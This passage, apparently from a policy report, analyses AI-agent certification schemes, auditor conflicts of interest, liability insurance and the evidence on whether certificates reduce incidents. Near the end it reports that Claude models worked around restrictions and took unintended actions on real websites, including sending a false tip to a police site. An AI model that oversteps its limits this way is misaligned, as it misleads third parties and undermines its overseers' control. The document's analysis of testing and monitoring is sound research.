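How much AIUC would lose depends on who pays the claims. Its other founder, Rajiv Dattani, said in the interview that it would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the risk. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so after large losses it would earn little or nothing. Dattani was describing a plan, but later accounts are consistent with it. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the voice-software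 company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy for an AI agent under the scheme in February 2026, with backing from traditional insurers. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes AIUC's stake as a partly contingent commission on a partner insurer's policies.

AIUC therefore risks its income, while the insurer risks its capital. The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $50,000 after costs from certifying an agent. Each policy AIUC has sold earns the insurer a profit of $24,000 a year if there are no claims, and AIUC receives 20 per cent of the combined profit on all its policies. AIUC then certifies a weak agent that it should have refused, and the agent causes an insured loss of $500,000.

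If AIUC has sold ten policies, the claim reduces its share of the profit from $48,000 to zero, but AIUC is still $2,000 better off than if it had refused the certificate. If it has sold 50 policies, the claim reduces its share from $240,000 to $140,000, a loss of twice what it earned from the certificate. But a weak agent doesn't always cause a claim, so even with 50 policies, AIUC would gain from refusing the agent only if the chance of such a claim were above 50 per cent.

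The founders' argument is therefore weakest now, while the insurance business is new, and should become stronger as that business grows. The example also leaves out Kvist's second point, that if losses were high, insurers would stop working with AIUC and the company would fail. That is a serious threat to a startup, but it encourages good testing only if insurers blame the losses on poor testing rather than bad luck.

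Neither argument applies to a certified agent that isn't insured through AIUC. Dattani expects that many low-risk products will need testing but no insurance. The hospital should ask whether the billing agent is insured, by whom and for how much. If the agent is insured, an insurer with its own money at risk has at least accepted the test results.

The outside auditors provide a partial check on AIUC, but they need its approval to do this work. Zeltser is right that their accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC alone. Schellman (2026) announced that ANAB, the American accreditation body, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001 and, separately, that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. An unofficial wiki page, AI Era's *AIUC-1*, appears to confuse the two when it calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". Like Schellman, BSI and Sensiba mention national accreditation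 only for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba's accreditation for AIUC-1 is provisional until it completes a witness audit, in which an observer watches the auditor at work. Auditors send their finished reports to AIUC, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains. An auditor that thought AIUC's own tests were too easy would have to raise this with the company that lets it work in the scheme.

### What each remedy would change

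Most remedies in use add someone to check the auditor's work but still let the vendor hire the auditor. More ambitious proposals would change who chooses the auditor or who loses money after a bad audit.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The vendor | The vendor | A higher body checks the certifier's competence and impartiality |
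| Peer review | The vendor | The vendor | Another accounting firm checks some finished work |
| HITRUST's central review | The vendor | The vendor | HITRUST checks every file before it issues a certificate |
| Random assignment | A regulator or the scheme owner | A central fund | An auditor can't win clients by being lenient |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The state can take away the verifier's licence |
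| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The company that judges the risk pays if it judges badly |

Accreditation deals with conflicts of interest mainly through rules. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, requires ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers to monitor their conflicts continuously and show how they remove or reduce each one. A certifier may point out where a client could improve but may not recommend specific solutions or carry out the client's internal audit under another name. AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. It would probably have to stop if it sought national accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17065, ISO's standard for product certifiers, similarly bans consulting.

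ISO's general standard for certifiers of management systems recognises that payment by clients is a potential threat to impartiality, but allows it because someone has to pay for certification. Accreditation bodies also charge the certifiers they supervise, so they face the same problem, though it is probably milder because most countries have only one or a few such bodies.

Peer review has a similar weakness, since accounting firms generally choose and pay their own reviewers. It also comes late, so a reviewer may find in 2028 that a firm's 2026 reports were worthless, after hospitals have already signed contracts based on them. The AICPA's new measures address the choice of files and the quality of the review, which should help against template reports, but an accountant who does just enough to pass can still charge less than one who does more.

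HITRUST reviews the assessment before it issues the certificate, and a firm can't choose a friendlier reviewer. But HITRUST also earns money from assessments, and it would lose revenue if vendors found its certificate too hard to get and went to a competitor. Its strictness therefore depends partly on how much it values its reputation over the next few years. Its analysts work from the evidence that the assessor chose to collect.

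Random assignment of auditors has the best evidence behind it, and a scheme owner could introduce it without a new law. HITRUST could assign its approved assessors to vendors, and AIUC could do the same with its auditors. Vendors would object that they need an auditor who knows their technology, and that a new firm would have to learn their systems every year. The scheme could meet much of this objection by assigning qualified specialists for two or three years at a time. Competition between schemes is a harder problem. The plants in Gujarat could not leave the state's audit programme, but a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could switch to a scheme that let it choose. The first scheme to assign auditors might lose customers unless buyers insisted on its certificate.

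### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

Under several American proposals, aimed mainly at developers of the most advanced models, the government would decide what results it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate organisations. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares AI developers' present position to Boeing deciding alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly.

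*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several legislative approaches to using verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a verifier's standards, but it failed. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely. Virginia has ordered a study.

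A licence gives the verifier something to lose, and a verifier that reports to the government can't tell only its client about the problems it finds. The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually still choose and pay the verifiers. If five verifiers compete for a handful of very large clients, the pressure to be lenient could be worse than in SOC 2, where no single client is so important. Protection from lawsuits would add to this pressure, because a lenient certificate would then be worth even more to the developer. Dattani makes a related criticism of SB 813, arguing that companies should bear the risks they create.

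A legislature could answer the main objection by combining licences with random assignment. The government would choose a verifier at random from the licensed list and collect the fee, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers might reasonably worry about showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose, so the licence would need strict confidentiality rules.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay the claims with its own capital, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. It might also pay for research that no single developer would fund. In another essay, the institute gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for protecting the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the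 whole street saves money on every house. AIUC's founders point out that American insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL, after electric wiring began to cause house fires.

Insurers know far less about AI than they knew about house fires. To set a price, they need to know how often losses occur and how large they are. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national database of AI incidents because this information is missing. AIUC's founders argue, correctly, that attack tests can fill part of the gap. But if a test showed that 3 per cent of attacks on the billing agent succeed, the insurer would still have to guess whether attackers will try 500 times a year or 10,000.

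Many of an insurer's customers may also use the same model, so one new attack could cause claims from all of them at once. CSIS suggests a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, like the US arrangement for nuclear accidents. The backstop would make insurance easier to get, but it would also give insurers less reason to prevent the largest losses.

Insurance also covers only harm that leads to a claim. If the agent sends a patient's refund to the wrong account and the hospital corrects it a week later, the patient will probably never sue, so the insurer has no reason to prevent such errors. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, as some have begun to do, instead of inspecting it. If the law required insurance but few companies sold it, small vendors might have to close even if their agents were safe.

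None of these proposals is likely to help a hospital that has to choose a billing agent this year, and most are aimed at much larger developers. But the hospital and the vendor's other customers could jointly hire the tester themselves. The Financial Stability Board's consultation on AI already discusses such pooled audits for banks, as AIUC notes in its response. If a thorough attack test costs $60,000 and all 200 of the vendor's hospital customers contribute, each pays $300. However, a hospital benefits from any repairs whether or not it contributes. If only 20 join, the price rises to $3,000 each, and some of those 20 may decide to wait for the others to pay.

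## Whether certified organisations have fewer incidents

Even a certificate from a strict auditor would be of little use to the hospital if certified vendors had as many incidents as other vendors. Scheme owners and governments claim that certified organisations have far fewer. HITRUST puts the yearly breach rate in the environments it certifies below 0.5 per cent, and British ministers say that firms with the country's basic security certificate are 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. Both figures concern ordinary IT security, where certificates have existed long enough to have a track record.

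### What would count as evidence

To test whether certification reduces incidents, researchers need incident counts for firms before and after certification, and for comparable uncertified firms over the same period. A before-and-after comparison alone can mislead. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) cites research showing that firms are more likely to invest in security in the year after a breach. A firm that gets certified after an unusually bad year would probably have fewer incidents the next year even without the certificate.

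The researcher also has to count the same kinds of incident in certified and uncertified firms. A phishing email that an employee deletes, the loss of an encrypted laptop and the theft of a million patient records could all count as incidents. Ideally, the count comes from an insurer, a regulator or customers, because a certified firm has a reason not to disclose incidents. But certification can make a firm look worse, since a firm that starts to read its logs may find intrusions it would previously have missed.

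The hardest problem in comparing incident rates is that firms choose whether to get certified. Suppose that, of 1,000 vendors, 500 are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of an incident each year, and 500 are careless and have a 10 per cent chance. A certificate that has no effect on security goes to 400 of the careful vendors and 100 of the careless ones. The 500 certified vendors would have about 18 incidents a year and the 500 uncertified vendors about 42, so the scheme owner could truthfully advertise that certified vendors have 57 per cent fewer incidents.

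The hospital might not mind, because it wants a safe vendor and in this example the certificate helps it find one. But a vendor deciding whether certification is worth the money, or a government considering making it compulsory, needs to know what the certificate itself changes. The hospital would also lose its advantage if every buyer insisted on the certificate and all 1,000 vendors obtained it.

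### HITRUST's 99.62 per cent

According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 0.38 per cent of certified environments reported a breach in 2025. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be a small part of a company. The rate was 0.64 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and 0.59 per cent in 2024.

HITRUST learns about breaches in three ways. Certified companies are contractually required to report them, outside assessors ask about them at the one-year interim assessment for an r2 certificate, and HITRUST's staff monitor public sources. The smaller e1 and i1 certificates expire after a year and have no interim assessment, so a breach at one of those companies could go uncounted if the company did not report it and it never became public.

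The pages on breach rates don't define a breach or give the number of environments or breaches. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the improvement from 2024 to 2025 is real. If there were 1,000 certified environments each year, the rates would correspond to about six breaches in 2024 and four in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. HITRUST nevertheless describes its results as "statistically proven outcomes".

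HITRUST also states that 0.56 per cent of environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". This equals the average of the four yearly rates, so it is probably a yearly figure. At those rates, an environment certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2 per cent chance of at least one breach.

When HITRUST (2026) announced the 99.62 per cent figure in April, it contrasted it with four surveys in which more than 40 per cent of organisations reported a breach. The surveys were by the British government, the accounting firm KPMG, the polling company Talker Research and the insurer Munich Re. The table shows them as HITRUST describes them.

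| Survey | Who answered | Share | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government, 2025 | UK businesses | 43% | A breach or attack | Previous 12 months |
| KPMG, 2024 | Security leaders at companies with revenue above $1 billion | 40% | An attack that led to a breach | "Recent" |
| Talker Research, 2025 | US executives and managers in cyber security | 43% | A data breach | Not given |
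| Munich Re, 2024 | Companies | 47% | A cyber security breach | Not given |

Only the British survey covers a definite period. In the other three, a company might have reported a breach from several years earlier. The British survey also counts attacks as well as breaches. Of the businesses that reported either, 85 per cent had faced phishing, and a phishing email could count even if it fooled nobody.

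The surveys also count whole organisations, while HITRUST counts environments. Suppose a company has 50 environments, each with HITRUST's reported yearly breach risk of 0.38 per cent. If breaches are independent, the company has about a 44 per cent chance of at least one in three years. It could then truthfully report a breach in a survey, even though each environment was as safe as the average HITRUST-certified one. Differences in counting could explain the whole gap between 0.38 and 40 per cent.

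The people reporting breaches also have different incentives. A manager answering a survey has little to lose by admitting a breach, but a HITRUST customer has to report it to the organisation that issued its certificate.

HITRUST has one better piece of evidence, which doesn't depend only on its customers. American healthcare organisations must report breaches of patient data to the government, which publishes those affecting at least 500 people. HITRUST looked at the 50 largest of the 710 breaches published in 2025 and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. But 50 cases are too few to prove much. If 2 per cent of the environments at risk were certified and certification made no difference, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of the 50 breaches occurred in a certified environment.

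The 99.62 per cent figure shows that known breaches in certified environments are rare. Even if HITRUST had missed two out of every three breaches, the yearly rate would be only a little above 1 per cent. HITRUST deserves credit for collecting this information, but the figure does not show how many breaches certification prevented. HITRUST could help by publishing its counts for each type of certificate and by tracking companies that were assessed but did not pass.

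None of these results can be applied to AI certificates. HITRUST launched its AI certification in 2024 but doesn't report a separate breach rate for it, and the AI chapter of the *Trust Report* has no breach figures.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. The certificate covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a firm assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. Certificates last a year, and suppliers need one for some government contracts. The National Cyber Security Centre's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025) gives a failure rate of 1.1 per cent.

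The reported reduction in insurance claims has grown quickly. In NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), certified small and medium-sized firms were 60 per cent less likely to need to make a claim. The next annual review raised the figure to 80 per cent fewer claims. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that this figure came from comparing 2022 claims by certified organisations with those by others that had the same policy but no certificate. By September 2024 the figure was 92 per cent, according to the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

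Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, confirms in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the 92 per cent figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. None of these publications gives the number of firms or claims, so the figure might come from a dozen claims or from thousands. They also don't mention any adjustment for a firm's size or industry, or explain why the figure rose from 60 to 92 per cent in two years although the basic set of controls had stayed the same.

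Ministers have treated the 92 per cent figure as settled. Clark cited it as cyber security minister in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. A year later, an MP asked how many of the organisations that had reported incidents were already in the scheme. Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied for the government that it holds no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident, then cited the same figure. According to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, the government also doesn't know how many payouts the free insurance makes, because the policy is a commercial arrangement. Without data on incidents or payouts, it can't check the figure against its own records.

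Others have overstated the evidence for the older figure of 80 per cent. In *UK Cyber Security Group Expands Cyber Essentials Support for UK Businesses*, a press release carried by CIO Influence, a certification body attributes the figure to a government evaluation that compared certified firms with "comparable businesses". The evaluators had only repeated the NCSC's number. They chose not to measure successful attacks themselves, because attacks may be infrequent and firms may not disclose them.

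The terms of the insurance make the comparison harder to interpret. A British firm with a turnover under £20 million can opt in to the free policy if its whole organisation is certified. The policy pays at most £25,000, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. Firms without a certificate presumably had to buy similar cover, and those that did may have expected to need it. A firm with a free policy may forget that it has one. Assured (2025) quotes a British government finding that policyholders rarely claim, even when they are eligible, because they don't consider it worthwhile.

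These differences could exaggerate a real effect. Suppose 1,000 uncertified policyholders have 100 incidents a year and claim for 50 of them, while 1,000 certified policyholders have 50 incidents and claim for four. Certified firms then have half as many incidents but make 92 per cent fewer claims. Differences in claiming would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, so certified firms probably have fewer incidents. Estimating how many fewer would require the insurer's data, and the analysis would still have to separate the effect of certification from existing differences between firms that seek it and firms that don't.

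Some evidence suggests that careful firms are more likely to seek certification. Certified firms in DSIT's evaluation thought it highly likely that they would have put the five controls in place anyway. If they were right, the certificate mostly identifies firms that were already careful. But 35 per cent gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified, so many holders may have had no special interest in security.

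St James's Place, a large financial company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the NCSC, the company reports a reduction of "around 80%" in security incidents, a figure unrelated to the insurance one. Because the company asked the whole network to certify, the result depends less on which businesses would have volunteered. But the company had no uncertified group for comparison, and it may have improved other safeguards at the same time.

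Companies that use the certificate to manage their suppliers are less sure of the benefit. In DSIT's survey, 8 per cent of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since they began using it this way, 35 per cent had not, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to say.

### Which attacks the five controls stop

Researchers have also examined which attacks would fail if a firm had all five controls. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) analysed 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99 per cent of them, and none were mitigated without the controls.

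*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) reported a more realistic test, with 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors. It found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of these, partly mitigated 29 per cent and failed to mitigate 1.5 per cent, according to DSIT's summary.

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues drew a fault tree for each of 45 real breaches. A fault tree is a diagram of the failures that combined to let the attacker succeed, and they used it to look for points where a control could have stopped the attack. They found that the five Cyber Essentials controls could stop most attacks at the beginning. Once an attacker had got further in, the organisation also needed other measures, such as backups and monitoring.

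This research shows how the Cyber Essentials controls would prevent incidents, which makes it plausible that they do, but it can't show how many they prevent in practice. A count of vulnerabilities gives the same weight to flaws that criminals exploit every day and ones they ignore. The results also depend on a firm having the controls everywhere, which a reviewer of a self-assessment may be unable to confirm. *Mind the security gap*, a master's dissertation on the scheme, notes that attackers have compromised prominent British organisations while they held the certificate.

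The five controls could protect the billing agent's servers but would do little against prompt injection, because a malicious instruction in plain English contains no malware to detect.

### ISO/IEC 27001, American hospitals and single controls

Peer-reviewed research on ISO/IEC 27001 has concentrated on share prices and profits. Malliouris and Simpson studied companies' share prices after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications and 145 Cyber Essentials certifications. Relative to the prices expected from market movements, share prices fell after ISO/IEC 27001 certification and rose after Cyber Essentials certification. They also describe an American study by Deane and colleagues of 111 ISO/IEC 27001 announcements, in which prices rose by an average of 0.72 per cent.

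Even if these results agreed, they would not show whether certified companies have fewer incidents. Investors react to the cost of certification and the new contracts it might bring, as well as to any reduction in risk. Some may take a certificate as a hint that the company has had an unpublicised breach. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that the value of complying with security standards can't yet be measured in a verifiable way.

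An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls in place. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations that held one but did not have Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising for a standard that lets organisations choose most of their controls.

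Research on American hospitals comes much closer to answering the question. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied a programme in which the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To receive the money, a hospital had to attest that it used the records in required ways and had analysed the security risks. This attestation was the hospital's own declaration to the government, without an accountant's opinion.

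The researchers matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. If attesting hospitals had always had fewer breaches because they were better run, that constant difference would cancel out.

Breaches by outsiders fell soon after attestation but did not fall further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. The early rise might mean that staff made mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or that hospitals had become better at noticing breaches. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by staff.

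This evidence is much stronger than a single breach rate because it includes a comparison group and a period before attestation. However, the attesting hospitals also received money and new record systems, so the security requirements may not have caused all of the changes, good or bad. The mixed results are also reason to distrust any claim that a certificate reduces "incidents" in general.

Insurance data can show which individual controls matter. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with records of cyber incidents. Companies that used automated tools to apply secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than companies that didn't. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password,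 were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and the control worked well only if it covered all of a company's important access points.

These are correlations, and a company that automates its settings probably does other things well too. But if the differences between controls are anywhere near this large, a certificate that gives every control equal weight, as HITRUST's ai1 does, could easily fail to reflect them. Nobody has published similar figures for prompt filters or limits on what an AI agent can do.

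### When a seal attracts the wrong firms

Sometimes less careful firms are the most eager for a certificate. In the 2000s, TRUSTe issued privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to check them for spyware.

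In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

Economists call this adverse selection. A site that spies on its visitors has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and if the seal is easy to get, such sites may seek it more often than honest ones. Edelman expresses the condition for a useful seal as an inequality:

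P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A trustworthy site must be more likely to have the seal than an untrustworthy one. Otherwise, a visitor who sees the seal should trust the site less.

TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. A competitor, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a weak positive sign. The comparison suggests that a scheme's strictness can determine whether its certificate is a good or bad sign about the holder.

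Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not exactly match TRUSTe's privacy rules. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to make changes. Edelman and TRUSTe could both be right. If certification led a site to cut its junk email from 50 messages a week per visitor to 30, TRUSTe would have improved the site, but it could still be worse than most sites without a seal.

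The same could happen with AI certificates if the vendors whose agents do badly in customers' own trials are the keenest to get one.

### Incidents at holders of AI certificates

Nobody appears to have published incident rates for holders of ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST's AI certification, STAR for AI or AIUC-1. The certificates are new, and people don't agree on what counts as an AI incident. Any claim that certified AI systems have fewer incidents therefore rests on analogy with ordinary IT or on how sensible the requirements look.

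Individual cases can still show what the certificates miss. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction.

In one test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

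Anthropic already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, and it also lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 among its credentials. Its public descriptions of these credentials don't mention internal evaluations. The auditor had no reason to examine the evaluations if they were out of scope. If they were in scope, the auditor should have checked that Anthropic had assessed the risks of giving models internet access and followed its own procedures. Even then, Anthropic could have passed by recording a decision to accept those risks.

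Two kinds of control would have mattered most. The first is a technical limit on what a model can do online during a test. For example, software could let the model read any website but submit forms only to approved sites. This would have blocked the false tip whatever the model decided to do, and an auditor could have checked it by trying to submit a form to another site. AIUC-1's requirement on unsafe tool calls comes closest to this kind of limit, but AIUC certifies agents that vendors put forward, so it would probably never have looked at a developer's internal tests. HITRUST certifies only deployed systems.

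The second is timely review of the model's actions. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on event logs and on monitoring an AI system in operation, but it sets no deadline for reading the logs. A rule requiring a person or another program to check every form submission within a day could have shortened the two-month delay considerably.

The false-tip case also shows why the definition of an incident matters. No outsider broke into Anthropic's systems and nobody stole any data, so a survey of security breaches could count the company as breach-free. But the billing agent's patients would care as much about a refund the agent misdirected by itself as about one an attacker stole.

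One company's experience can't establish whether certificates reduce incidents. Other developers may have had similar incidents but not looked for them or not disclosed them. A researcher who counted public reports would rate Anthropic worse for publishing its own.

### A study that could be done

The most direct study would follow certified and uncertified vendors of AI agents for a year and count serious incidents. The number of vendors it needs depends mainly on how common incidents are. Suppose a share p₁ of uncertified vendors and a share p₂ of certified vendors have at least one incident. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many vendors:

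n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Uncertified vendors with an incident | Certified vendors with an incident | Vendors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 0.76% | 0.38% | 6,160 |

The last row uses HITRUST's breach rate for 2025 and assumes the rate would be twice as high without certification. Recruiting more than 12,000 vendors of AI agents would be impractical. The researchers also could not reach the total by counting customers instead, because 200 hospitals that use the same billing agent share its weaknesses and may all have the same incident at once.

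A smaller study could measure resistance to attack. The researchers would recruit 200 vendors that want an AIUC-1 certificate but haven't started the process. They would draw lots to choose 100 vendors to begin immediately, and the other 100 would wait a year. Because chance decides which vendors start first, careful vendors should be about equally common in both groups.

Independent testers would attack every agent before the draw and again a year later, before the second group starts, without knowing which agents were certified. In each round, every agent would face 200 attempts to cause one kind of harm, such as sending money to the wrong account, and the second round would use new attacks. If attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time on average, and agents typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points, a study with 100 agents in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance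 of detecting a fall of four percentage points. The two rounds would require 80,000 attacks, a small fraction of the number in Gray Swan's public contest.

Customers should also report incidents directly to the researchers every month. The researchers could count any unauthorised payment, disclosure of data or change to a record as an incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. With only 200 vendors, the study could reliably detect a halving of incidents only if about a third of the uncertified vendors had one during the year. Even if incidents were rarer, the reports would give insurers and later researchers a first estimate of how common they are.

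Some vendors in the waiting group might improve their agents early because they know an audit is coming, which would make the certificate look less effective than it is. Others might drop out, so the researchers should keep testing every agent they can and analyse each one in the group the draw assigned it to. An insurer could pay for the study, since the results would help it decide whether to offer certified vendors a discount. AIUC should not choose the attacks or the testers, because certified vendors may have tuned their agents to its tests.
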